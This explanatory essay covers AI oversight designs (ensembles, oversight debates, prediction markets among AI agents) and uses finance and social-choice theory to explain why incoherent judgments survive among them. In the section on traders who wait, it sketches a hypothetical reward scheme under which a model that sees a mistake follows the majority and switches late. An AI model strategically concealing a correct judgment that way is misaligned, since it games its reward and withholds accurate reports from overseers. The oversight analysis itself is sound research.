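# Why incoherent judgments can persist in ensembles of AI evaluators and debaters

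## What incoherent judgments are and how agents are supposed to correct them

AI models now grade other models' answers, assign probabilities to future events, and argue for or against disputed claims. A model that scores, ranks or assigns probabilities is an evaluator, and its judgments are incoherent when they cannot all be correct. Researchers who want to supervise powerful AI systems have designed procedures in which several models check one another, and part of the argument for these procedures is an analogy with arbitrage in economics. When two prices are inconsistent, a trader can profit from the difference, and the trading itself makes the prices consistent again. By analogy, contradictions among AI judgments should disappear once other agents have a reason to look for them. The analogy is imperfect, though, and incoherent judgments can survive even when many agents could in principle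 correct them.

### Probabilities that break the rules, preferences that run in a circle

Suppose someone puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 50% and the chance of no rain at 60%. Exactly one of these will happen, so the chances should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%. If this person treats probabilities as fair prices, they will be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and pay back only $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Dutch Book Arguments* (Peterson, 2020) explains that each bet looks acceptable on its own, but together they lose money whatever happens.

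The simplest Dutch book against an AI forecaster works the same way. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) gives the example of a hypothetical model that assigns the Democratic and Republican parties a 60% chance each of winning the same presidential election. A trader sells the forecaster two tickets, one on each party, for 60 cents apiece. Each ticket pays $1.00 if its party wins. If either party wins, the trader pays out $1.00 of the $1.20 collected and keeps 20 cents. If a third party wins, the trader keeps the whole $1.20. The trader doesn't need an opinion about the election. Had the forecaster said 40% for each party, in a race with no third candidate, the trader would have bought both tickets for 80 cents and collected $1.00.

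De Finetti's *La prévision* (1937) gave the theory its classic form. A set of probabilities is coherent if it fits at least one complete and consistent assignment of probabilities to everything that could happen. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states de Finetti's theorem as follows: probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists. If the probabilities break the rules, somebody can build a Dutch book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* has a recipe for each rule. If they obey the rules, no finite set of bets priced at those probabilities wins for certain.

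This test doesn't depend on how the election turns out, so it is useful for judging forecasts that won't be resolved for years. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence as the largest profit a trader can guarantee per dollar of total stake. The forecaster with two 60% answers scores 10 cents, because the trader makes 20 cents on two $1 tickets. The score also gives the size of the correction needed. Lowering both answers by ten points, to 50%, makes them coherent, and any correction must move at least one answer by ten points or more.

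Preferences can also be incoherent. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in either case takes the cup with less sugar. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because it is sweeter. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. An exploiter can start the drinker with a free one-lump cup, swap it for three lumps, swap that for two, and then charge a small sum to go back to one. The drinker welcomes every swap but ends up paying for the cup they started with. An AI evaluator that compares answers in pairs can produce the same kind of preference cycle.

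This is a money pump. A well-known objection is that a drinker who foresees the whole series of swaps will take the three lumps and refuse the next swap. Gustafsson answers by reordering the offers. The exploiter first asks for a small payment to keep the one-lump cup. If the drinker refuses, the next offer is two lumps, and if the drinker refuses that too, the last offer is three. Reasoning backwards, the drinker would take three lumps over one at the last offer. The middle offer is therefore really a choice between two lumps and three, and the drinker would take two. That makes the opening offer a choice between two lumps and one lump with a small fee, and the drinker prefers to pay. This pump works even on a drinker with foresight, but someone has to design it carefully.

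### Coherence, accuracy and agreement

A coherent forecaster can be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a dogmatist who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. The dogmatist's probabilities are consistent with one another, so no bookmaker can build a Dutch book against them. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question also passes several logical checks, including the one that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to one.

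Incoherence carries some information about accuracy, because a contradiction proves that something is wrong. Scored by squared error, where lower is better, the two 60% answers get 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whichever party wins. Two answers of 50% would have scored 0.50 either way. Any incoherent set of forecasts can be changed to guarantee a better average score across the questions. But the improvement may be tiny, and a coherent forecaster who was certain that the losing party would win would have scored 2.00, so coherence proves very little about accuracy.

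Evaluators can agree with one another and still be incoherent. If nine evaluators all give each party 60%, their average is also 60% for each party, and the trader can still make 20 cents. Two forecasters who say 70–30 and 20–80 disagree sharply, but each is coherent. A single model can also agree with itself and be incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar put their questions to the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B five times and got identical answers 95% of the time, but its answers to different questions still contradicted one another. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Kohli (2026) gave nine models 1,000 items from a language-reasoning test in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them.

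### Three designs for an overseer who cannot check the answers

People rely on models to correct each other because, for many tasks, a person can't usefully judge the answer by looking at it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in the social sciences. The project contains many small decisions with several defensible options each, plus unwritten requirements, such as not calculating hundreds of statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to grade the finished paper directly. The difficulty with forecasts is simpler, because the events they predict haven't happened yet.

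Scalable oversight is the general problem of how a limited overseer can supervise a more capable system. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a solution has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning it is assessing. In some proposals, a single model criticises its own work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists such self-critique alongside debate and market making. The main designs in which several agents are meant to correct one another are ensembles, debates and markets.

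In an ensemble, several evaluators judge the same item and a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, a mean or a median, combines their judgments. Kohli traces the intuition behind this to the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more often than chance and the voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and approaches certainty. On yes-or-no questions, three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 78% of the time, and nine such voters do so about 90% of the time.

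"Debate" refers to two different procedures. In an oversight debate, two AI debaters argue opposing sides and a separate judge decides. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a zero-sum game in which both debaters see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements before the judge picks a winner. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of objections to a point simple enough to decide, rather than survey every possible destination. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in any given setting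 is an empirical question.

In a discussion debate, several models with no fixed sides see each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. A final vote or summary gives the result, and no model wins or loses.

In a prediction market, agents trade instead of arguing. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents start with $100 each and trade one after another on which of two answers is correct. An automated market maker always quotes a price, which the agents can read as a probability. Each agent sees the current price and buys when its own confidence is higher. Agents that are often right accumulate money, which lets them move later prices further. The pricing formula is a market scoring rule, which pays traders for moving the price toward the outcome. Under the standard version of this rule, an agent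 maximises its expected profit by trading on what it really believes.

### Why correction should work, and what it needs

Traders are expected to correct incoherent prices because they can profit by doing so. By de Finetti's theorem, every incoherent set of prices offers a sure profit to whoever finds it, and taking that profit changes the prices. For example, a trader who sells tickets on both parties at 60 cents pushes both prices down, and can keep selling at a sure profit as long as the two add up to more than a dollar. If this trader is slow, another will take the profit first. Trading stops when no sure profit remains, and at that point, by the same theorem, the prices are coherent. They may still be inaccurate, since 60–40 and 40–60 are equally coherent.

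A corrector is an agent that stands to gain by exposing an inconsistent judgment or betting against it. Markets have correctors by design, and so do oversight debates, where a debater can win by catching the opponent in a contradiction. An ensemble has none, because voting doesn't reward anyone for spotting a contradiction, and its designer can only hope that errors cancel when the votes are counted. Discussion debate falls between these cases, because a model can point out another's contradiction but gains nothing by it. Even where correctors exist, the argument that they will remove incoherent judgments holds only under four conditions.

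Before incoherent judgments can be corrected, someone has to notice that they conflict. An evaluator usually answers one question at a time, for different people in separate sessions, so no one may ever see both halves of a contradiction. The corrector also has to know how the questions are logically related, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that building a Dutch book may require knowing a very complicated logical truth. Searching for conflicts is also laborious. The calculation that finds the best Dutch book is fast relative to the number of outcomes it has to distinguish, but that number can double with each added yes-or-no question, so twenty unrelated questions give more than a million combinations.

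Agents need an incentive to correct the conflict. A Dutch book costs the incoherent party money only if the bets take place and somebody settles them. That party might never meet a clever bookmaker, or might decline to bet. Bets can't be settled until the true answer is known, and Paleka and colleagues wrote 3,000 consistency checks on questions that do not resolve until 2028. Whoever corrects the conflict has to bear costs and risks in the meantime, and finance has the most to add on this problem. In an oversight debate, the reward is the judge's verdict, so a debater gains nothing by exposing a contradiction that the judge fails to see.

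The correction also has to change the faulty judgment itself. Nobody can trade against the probabilities that a language model states in a chat, and Andrews and Sarkar say explicitly that their "profits" only measure incoherence. After someone computes the 20 cents, the model will still give the next user the same two answers. Trading in a market moves the price but may not change the beliefs of the agents behind it. In an oversight debate, the judgment that matters is the judge's. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that the accuracy of human judges rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.61% after it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* raises the danger that a judge reaches the right verdict but comes away with a slanted reading of the evidence, which the judge can then carry into later decisions.

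Finally, the agents correcting a judgment must not share its error. A trader can make a Dutch book without knowing who will win the election, but must still see the connection that the forecaster missed. If every agent in the market comes from the same training and treats the same two questions as unrelated, nobody collects the sure profit. Shared error does more damage when a judgment is coherent but wrong, because then there is no sure profit and only an agent that knows better has a reason to bet. Such agents may be scarcer than a head count suggests. Begin and colleagues estimated that ten copies of one model carried about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters.

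## Finance models in which correcting a price does not pay

The trader who sold two 60-cent tickets on the same election collected the money at the start and could not lose it. Arbitrage in financial markets is rarely that safe. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) imagine two identical German government bond futures contracts, one trading in London at DM240,000 and the other in Frankfurt at DM245,000. An arbitrageur who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt gains DM5,000 once the two prices meet. Both exchanges require a deposit first, DM3,000 in London and DM3,500 in Frankfurt. If the Frankfurt price then rises to DM250,000, the Frankfurt exchange demands another DM5,000 immediately. An arbitrageur who can find the money still makes a certain profit in the end. One who can't has to close the position at a loss, even though the prices would eventually have met.

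Economists use the term "limits to arbitrage" for the costs, risks and constraints that stop traders from correcting a mispricing they can see. In each of the four models below, at least some traders know that the price is wrong but leave it wrong because correcting it doesn't pay. The models are about securities, so they apply to AI evaluators only by analogy, and each analogy fails in some respect.

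### Investors who withdraw their money after a loss

Shleifer and Vishny's model has one asset and three periods. The asset is worth V. Arbitrageurs know this from the start, and in period 3 the other traders learn it too, so the price is then certain to equal V. Until then the price also depends on noise traders, whose demand moves for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. They are too pessimistic, and spend only V minus a shock S on the asset. The arbitrageurs spend D. There is one unit for sale, so its price is the total that buyers spend on it:

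p = V − S + D

Arbitrageurs could restore the correct price by spending as much as the shock took away, but in the model their funds are too small.

Their funds in period 2 depend on their results, because the money belongs to outside investors who don't understand the strategy and can only look at returns. If the arbitrageurs start with F1 and invest D1 of it, then in period 2 they have

F2 = F1 − a·D1(1 − p2/p1)

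The expression D1(1 − p2/p1) is the loss on the position, and a is the amount by which the fund shrinks for each dollar lost. At a = 0, investors replace whatever the arbitrageurs lose. At a = 1, investors neither add nor withdraw money. Above 1, investors also withdraw some of the remaining money.

Suppose the asset is worth 1, the arbitrageurs have 0.2 and invest all of it, and the first shock is 0.3. The price in period 1 is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.90. In period 2 the noise traders become more pessimistic, and the shock grows to 0.4. The new price depends on the arbitrageurs' funds and the funds depend on the new price, so both equations have to hold at once. The solutions are:

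| Response to losses (a) | Price in period 2 | Funds left | Units of the asset held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

At a = 2, for example, a price fall from 0.90 to 0.72 costs the arbitrageurs a fifth of their 0.2, or 0.04. Investors withdraw another 0.04, which leaves 0.12 and gives the price of 1 − 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.72. The arbitrageurs held 0.22 units in period 1, so they have sold a quarter of their holding at a price they know is far too low. At a = 3 they have no funds left, and the price is the same as it would be without arbitrageurs.

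The shock grew by 0.10, but at a = 2 the price fell by 0.18. Shleifer and Vishny prove that when arbitrageurs start out fully invested, the price falls by more than any increase in the shock, and that the effect gets stronger as a rises. The lower price also raises the return on correcting it. Buying at 0.90 and holding until period 3 earns 11%, while buying at 0.72 earns 39%. On average, arbitrageurs in this model make money and push prices toward value, but they have the least money when the price is most wrong.

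This assumes that the arbitrageurs invest everything, which is their best choice only if the chance of a second shock is below about 29% at a = 2, or about 17% at a = 3. Otherwise they keep some cash in reserve. In Shleifer and Vishny's own example, with a = 1.2 and a 50% chance of a second shock, the arbitrageurs invest only 0.174 of their 0.2. The price in period 1 is then 0.874 instead of 0.90, so the fear of withdrawals weakens the correction before anyone withdraws money. In the lecture notes *Limits of Arbitrage*, Franzoni (2026) calls this precautionary deleveraging.

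The investors are acting reasonably, because they can't tell whether a loss came from bad luck, noise traders becoming more confused, or an incompetent manager. If they were sure of the manager's ability, a loss caused by noise traders would be a reason to expect higher returns.

How much this matters in practice is debatable, because investors may be slow to leave, some funds lock in their investors' money, and arbitrageurs with fresh money could step in. Shleifer and Vishny reply that lock-ups are uncommon, that lenders usually demand repayment as soon as the collateral loses value, and that outsiders seldom have the experience to take over in a specialised market. They also concede that a strong response to past returns can help. If the price recovers gradually, the first gains attract new money, which speeds up the rest of the recovery.

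The weight that a combining rule gives each AI evaluator in an ensemble is somewhat like an investor's capital. Suppose the designer adjusts the weights before the truth is known, according to how closely each evaluator agrees with the current consensus. Four evaluators give a claim a 70% chance of being true, and a fifth, which is right, gives it 20%. With equal weights, the mean is 60%. The designer then weights each evaluator by one minus its distance from that mean. The four get 0.9 each and the dissenter gets 0.6, which is a seventh of the total instead of a fifth. If the four then drift to 80%, the weighted mean rises to 71%, whereas equal weights would have kept it at 68%. The error grows faster because the dissenter has lost influence for disagreeing with evaluators that are wrong.

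A dissenter that loses weight in the ensemble can still keep its answer, though, whereas an arbitrageur that loses funds has to sell. The designer can also set a = 0 without giving anything up, by leaving the weights unchanged until the questions resolve. But the price in Shleifer and Vishny's model is certain to be right in period 3, while many questions put to AI evaluators have no date on which anyone learns the answer. A dissenter that loses its weight on such questions may never get it back.

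### The risk from other traders' future mistakes

Even an arbitrageur who invests only their own money may have to sell before the price recovers. In the model in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990), this risk is enough to keep two assets with identical dividends at different prices.

People in the model live for two periods, buying assets when young and selling them all to the next generation when old. Both assets pay the same certain dividend r in every period. Anyone can exchange a unit of the safe asset for one unit of goods at any time, so its price is always 1. The other asset, which De Long and colleagues call unsafe, exists in a fixed quantity and is worth whatever the next generation will pay for it.

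A share μ of each generation are noise traders, who misjudge the next period's price by an amount ρ. This amount changes at random from one generation to the next, with average ρ* and variance σ². The other investors are sophisticated, which here means that they have correct expectations. Everybody dislikes risk, to a degree γ. The price of the unsafe asset is then

p = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²)

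The 1 is the fundamental value, which would be the price without noise traders. The second term is the mood of the current generation. It raises the price when noise traders are more optimistic than usual, lowers it when they are less optimistic than usual, and averages to zero. The third term is their permanent bias. If noise traders are too optimistic on average, this term raises the price in every period.

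The last term compensates investors for risk, and it always lowers the price. Investors who buy the asset today must later sell it to a generation whose mood nobody can predict, so they buy only at a discount. The discount grows with investors' dislike of risk, the variance of the noise traders' mistakes, and the square of the noise traders' share of the population.

In an example where the dividend is 5%, half the investors are noise traders with no average bias, σ is 0.1 and γ is 1, the last term is about 0.09. The unsafe asset therefore sells for 91 cents on average, while the safe asset sells for a dollar. A typical change in the noise traders' mood moves the price by about 5 cents. The asset can also be overpriced. If noise traders overestimated the next price by one cent on average, the third term would add 10 cents, and the average price would be about $1.01.

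A sophisticated investor can see that the same dividend costs 9% less in one form than in the other, but must sell next period and has no reason to expect a smaller discount then. The expected gain from holding the cheaper asset is only its slightly better yield, worth about half a cent per unit each period, while the price could easily move by ten times as much. So investors buy a limited amount and the gap stays open. De Long and colleagues write that noise traders "create their own space" because dividends are certain and the only risk in this economy comes from the noise traders themselves.

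The result depends on arbitrageurs having short horizons. An investor who could hold an underpriced asset forever would buy it, collect the dividends and ignore later price changes. According to De Long and colleagues, noise trader risk is an important deterrent only when mistaken beliefs last at least about as long as arbitrageurs' horizons. Lasting mistakes also make the price more volatile. An earlier draft of *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) gives a formula for this volatility when misjudgments carry over from one period to the next. With a dividend of 5% and a carry-over of 90%, the price swings seven times as widely as it would with fresh mistakes of the same size in every period.

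The claim about identical assets is also fragile. Gromb and Vayanos (2010) point out in *Limits of Arbitrage*, a survey of this literature, that the two prices would be equal if the economy had a final date. They also report Loewenstein and Willard's (2006) finding that the gap closes if the interest rate adjusts to supply and demand, if prices cannot become negative, or if borrowing is limited. Gromb and Vayanos conclude that the gap between identical assets may not be robust, but that other people's unpredictable demand is still an obstacle to arbitrage. When two assets are similar but not identical, the obstacle doesn't depend on these special assumptions.

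An AI agent's horizon is the time at which its designer pays it. Suppose a group of agents trades on a question that won't resolve until 2028, but the designer needs results sooner and pays each agent according to Friday's market price. An agent that knows the price is too high must predict what the other agents will believe on Friday, because it can lose by betting against the price if their mistakes push it even higher. If the designer paid only when the question resolved, the agent could ignore what the others will believe.

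Even with weekly payment, the discount in the formula disappears if γ is zero. An AI agent has no savings to protect and no built-in reason to avoid risk, although training on human writing might give it one, as might its reward. For example, an agent that maximises the logarithm of its wealth will turn down some bets that are favourable on average, because a large loss lowers its reward more than an equal gain raises it.

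AI models may also be more predictable than noise traders. GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers hardly changed when Andrews and Sarkar repeated their questions, would create little risk of this kind for anyone trading against it. But a bet against a perfectly stable mistake still earns nothing if the designer settles it at a price that contains the same mistake, whereas the unsafe asset pays a dividend while its owner waits for the price to correct.

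### Traders who wait for one another

Traders may leave a price uncorrected even when they have plenty of money, no aversion to risk and no deadline. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002) model such traders in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*. Once enough of them have noticed the mistake, they could correct the price together at any time, but they delay because none of them knows when the others will act.

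In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, a single arbitrageur can't move the price. Less rational "behavioural traders" absorb every order at the old price until a critical share of the arbitrageurs has traded against them. The arbitrageurs learn of the mispricing one after another, and none of them knows whether they learned early or late. A bet against the price costs money for as long as it stays open, because the trader pays fees on borrowed shares and ties up capital in deposits. An arbitrageur can avoid some of these costs by waiting, but earns nothing if the correction comes first. The best time to bet is when the chance of a correction in the next instant, multiplied by the size of the mispricing, equals the cost of holding the bet over that instant.

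Suppose an asset's value is 20% below its price and a bet against it costs 2% of the price per month. Betting pays once the chance of a correction reaches 10% a month. Suppose also that the news of the overpricing spreads steadily, reaching all the arbitrageurs after 24 months. The share of arbitrageurs who must bet against the asset to correct its price starts at 75% and falls steadily to zero over 36 months, as the behavioural traders lose confidence. If each arbitrageur acted on hearing the news, the price would correct after 12 months, because half of them would know by then and the required share would have fallen to half.

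If the arbitrageurs regard every possible starting date as equally likely, Abreu and Brunnermeier's formula implies that each waits six months and the price corrects after 16 months. At a holding cost of 4% a month, each waits 21 months. The price is then still wrong in month 24, when every arbitrageur knows it is wrong, and it corrects in month 26.

Abreu and Brunnermeier argue that a mispricing can persist because it never becomes common knowledge among arbitrageurs. The familiar argument against this is that everyone knows the mispricing must end by a certain date, so everyone should trade against it just before that date, then just before everyone else, and so on back to the present. Abreu and Brunnermeier answer that this reasoning has no agreed starting point, because the last arbitrageur to hear the news thinks they might be the first. By month 24 everyone knows about the mispricing,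 but only the first to hear can be sure that everyone does. By month 48, if the mispricing could last that long, everyone would know that everyone knows, but would not know that everyone knows that. Common knowledge would require this chain to continue without end.

The delay gets longer if the news spreads more slowly, if the critical share is higher, or if bets cost more to hold. It gets shorter if the mispricing is larger, and in the example nobody would wait if the gap were 24% or more. Shleifer and Vishny's fully invested arbitrageurs instead retreat as the gap widens, because they can run out of money and so are least able to act against large errors. Traders in the other model have enough money to find large errors the most tempting.

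In *Bubbles and Crashes*, by Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), the mispricing grows over time, and rational traders keep holding an asset they know to be overpriced because its price is rising faster than the return on safe investments. Each trader sells when the chance of a crash, multiplied by the size of the bubble, outweighs the extra growth. If news of the overpricing spreads slowly enough and behavioural traders can absorb enough selling, the rational traders never burst the bubble, and it ends only for an outside reason. A public event can have an effect out of proportion to its content, because all the traders see it at the same moment and can act together.

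Majority voting among AI evaluators also requires a critical mass. On a panel of nine, four evaluators that spot a mistake can't change the verdict on their own. They still have no reason to wait, because voting correctly carries no penalty and all nine can vote at once. Waiting benefits an evaluator only if the procedure penalizes early dissent. For example, a designer might reward each model in every round of a debate for agreeing with the majority, and give a bonus at the end to the models that abandoned a mistake before the majority did. A model that sees the mistake then does best to follow the majority for a while and switch just before the others.

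The designer of such a panel can remove the problem far more easily than a stock exchange could. If the designer collects every model's answer privately and at the same time, no model can wait for the others. Showing all the models the same objection at once has the effect of a public event. A market with an automated market maker doesn't require a critical mass, since one agent with enough money can move the price by any amount.

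### Judgments that nobody can bet against

Traders who don't own an overpriced asset can bet against it by selling it short. They borrow it, sell it, and buy it back later, at a lower price if they were right. Gromb and Vayanos summarize Miller (1977) as showing that when short selling is impossible, pessimists can't trade and the price reflects the views of the most optimistic investors.

Suppose ten people value a ticket that may pay $1. Their valuations are 5 cents, 15 cents and so on up to 95 cents, so the average is 50 cents. Two tickets are for sale and each person can buy one. The two most optimistic people get them, at a price somewhere between 75 and 85 cents. The other eight think this is too much, but they can only refuse to buy. The price is the same whether they value the ticket at 60 cents or at nothing.

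Gromb and Vayanos describe later work that both extends and limits Miller's conclusion. Harrison and Kreps (1978) showed that with repeated trading the price can exceed even the most optimistic valuation, because buyers also pay for the chance to resell to someone who becomes even more optimistic. Diamond and Verrecchia (1987) found no overpricing when people disagree because they have different private information. Traders in their model know that some bad news can't reach the market, and they lower the price to allow for it. Miller's conclusion therefore holds only if buyers don't consider why nobody is selling.

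A ban on short selling also affects which incoherent prices survive. Suppose a market on a two-candidate race sells tickets that pay a dollar if the named candidate wins. If the two prices add up to less than a dollar, traders will correct them by buying both tickets for a sure profit. If they add up to more, the prices can persist, because the sure profit comes from selling both tickets, and traders can't sell tickets they don't own. A market can avoid this by also offering tickets that pay if a candidate loses, because buying one amounts to the same bet as selling the ticket that pays if that candidate wins.

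Short selling is often possible but expensive. Gromb and Vayanos show that if it costs c per unit, an asset that outside investors are eager to hold can sell for c more than another asset with exactly the same payoff. Arbitrageurs can't profit from the difference because the short sale would use up all of it. Ordinary trading costs can leave prices either too high or too low. If it costs 3 cents to buy or sell a ticket, the two prices in the election can add up to anything between 94 cents and $1.06 without anyone being able to profit.

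Keeping a short position open usually costs more than keeping a long one open. Abreu and Brunnermeier note that this difference would make overpricing last longer than underpricing in their 2002 model.

AI systems become one-sided in this way when they select for high scores. If ten evaluators score a set of draft answers and the system delivers the draft with the highest single score, one inflated score is enough to get a bad draft delivered, even if the other nine evaluators score it low. The same thing happens on a platform where agents can endorse a claim but can't oppose it.

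Taking the mean or the median largely removes this bias, because low scores then count as well. An oversight debate goes further by assigning one debater to argue the opposing case, much as a short seller bets against a price. The designer can also adjust for the selection, as Diamond and Verrecchia's traders do, by marking down any score that was chosen for being the highest. None of these methods requires borrowing an asset, which makes short selling expensive.

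Costs apply to AI ensembles more directly than the ban does. Looking for contradictions takes computing time, and an agent that pays for its own computing won't spend two dollars to find an error that earns it one dollar. Small contradictions will then survive for the same reason small mispricings do, unless the designer pays for the search.

### How the obstacles fit together

Gromb and Vayanos fit most of these obstacles into one small model. Arbitrageurs trade an asset A and protect themselves with a related asset B, whose price is correct. Outside investors want to buy u units of A whatever it costs, so the arbitrageurs have to sell those units short. The price of A is

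p = d + α·s²(1 − k²)u + c

Here d is A's expected payoff, α is the arbitrageurs' dislike of risk, s² is the variance of A's payoff, k is the correlation between the payoffs of A and B, and c is the cost of short selling. The middle term is a product, so it is zero if any of its factors is zero. Outside demand therefore doesn't push the price up if the arbitrageurs are indifferent to risk, or if B is a perfect substitute for A. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the factor 1 − k² is 0.19, so almost a fifth of the effect remains.

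Noise trader risk arises when arbitrageurs have to sell early and u is unpredictable. A's price then varies more than its payoff and follows B's price less closely, so B is a weaker hedge against A.

A lack of capital can keep prices apart even if the formula contains no risk and no short-selling cost. Suppose A and B have identical payoffs, so buying one and shorting the other carries no risk, but the payoff may differ from the expected amount by up to e per unit. To be safe in the worst case, lenders require a deposit of e per unit on each side of the trade. If closing the gap completely takes a trade of u units, the arbitrageurs need 2ue of their own money. For 100 units and a payoff that can vary by $10 either way, they need $2,000. With less, the two prices stay apart.

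If arbitrageurs already hold the asset when its price falls, they lose part of the money they need for deposits and may have to sell, which lowers the price again. The withdrawals in Shleifer and Vishny's model produce the same spiral. Gromb and Vayanos add that each arbitrageur ignores the damage their forced sales do to the others. In some cases everyone, including the outside investors, would be better off if all the arbitrageurs had taken smaller positions from the start.

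AI agents have hardly any of these limits. They have no clients who might leave and no broker asking for a deposit, and their risk aversion depends on how developers trained and rewarded them. A designer could remove most of the obstacles in these models by giving agents unlimited play money, rewarding them in proportion to their profits, settling bets only at resolution, and letting them bet in either direction for free.

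Designers have good reasons not to go that far. They may need to score agents before the truth is known, and computing costs money. A limited budget, like the one in Begin and colleagues' market, also keeps an agent that often loses from moving the price much. Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs lose their funds while they are right, because the price moves further from the correct value before returning to it. By contrast, an agent that has lost money on resolved questions has usually been wrong, and in that case limiting its funds is useful.

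The four models also assume that some traders know the true value, or at least have a better estimate of it than the market price. Someone overseeing AI evaluators usually can't tell which of them, if any, knows more. A budget that stops a well-informed agent from correcting the price also stops a confident but mistaken agent from distorting it, and the overseer must set the budget before knowing which kind of agent it will restrain.

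## How voting and averaging keep or create inconsistency

Nothing in an ensemble corrects inconsistencies, so whether its verdicts are consistent depends on its members and on the rule that combines their judgments. Even when each evaluator's judgments are consistent, majority votes and medians can produce verdicts that contradict one another.

### Majority votes that contradict each other

Suppose three evaluators check a research paper written by an AI agent. They vote on whether the data are sound (P), whether the analysis is correct (Q), and whether both P and Q are true.

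| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Evaluator 2 | yes | no | no |
| Evaluator 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each evaluator's judgments are consistent, but the panel approves the data, approves the analysis, and denies that both are in order, each by two votes to one. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already found the same pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit also describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device works, and that the loss of pay is bearable, but all three employees vote against buying it because each rejects a different premise.

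List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They set three conditions for a combining rule:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of members' judgments, provided each member's own judgments are rational.
- Anonymity: the result doesn't depend on which member holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the verdict on a claim depends only on which members accept that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

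The theorem is that no such rule always gives verdicts that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Verdicts are complete if they include each claim or its negation, consistent if they never include both, and deductively closed if they include whatever follows from the claims accepted. The theorem applies to any group of two or more that judges P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q".

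The table above contains the proof for three evaluators. P, Q, and "not both" each have two supporters, so by anonymity and systematicity the rule must treat them alike. If it accepts all three, its judgments contradict each other. If it rejects all three, it must accept "P and Q" to be complete, but that implies P, which it rejected.

Majority voting doesn't create contradictions on unrelated questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, it can do so exactly when the questions include three or more claims that can't all be true but could be if any one were dropped. One such set is P, Q and "not both P and Q". Giving some evaluators more votes than others doesn't solve the problem in general. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) recounts how Dietrich and List extended the impossibility result to a broad class of logics,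 in which any rule that decides each claim separately and respects unanimous verdicts must match a single member's verdicts on every claim.

A designer can escape the theorem by giving up one of its conditions. The panel could vote only on P and Q and derive the rest, which gives up systematicity. The paper then passes, although two of the three evaluators would fail it, and somebody has to decide which claims count as premises. Letting one evaluator decide everything gives consistent results but wastes the others' judgments. With k claims, the panel could also accept only those supported by more than (k − 1)/k of its members, which is two thirds for three claims and 90% for ten. The accepted claims never contradict one another, but many questions get no answer, including all three in the table.

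Majority voting also produces consistent judgments if the evaluators can be ordered from left to right so that, on every claim, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are on the other. The majority then always agrees with the middle evaluator, whose judgments are consistent. List and Pettit mention discussion as a possible way to bring members' views closer to this pattern, but don't assume it succeeds.

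### Rankings that run in a circle

Condorcet found the corresponding problem for rankings in 1785. Suppose one evaluator ranks three drafts X, Y, Z from best to worst, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The panel's majority preferences are circular, like those of the coffee drinker in Gustafsson's money pump, even though each member's ranking is consistent.

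Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. If the system picks a draft by knockout, whoever sets the order of the comparisons can make any of the three win. If X meets Y first, X wins and then loses to Z. If Y meets Z first, X wins overall, and if X meets Z first, Y does.

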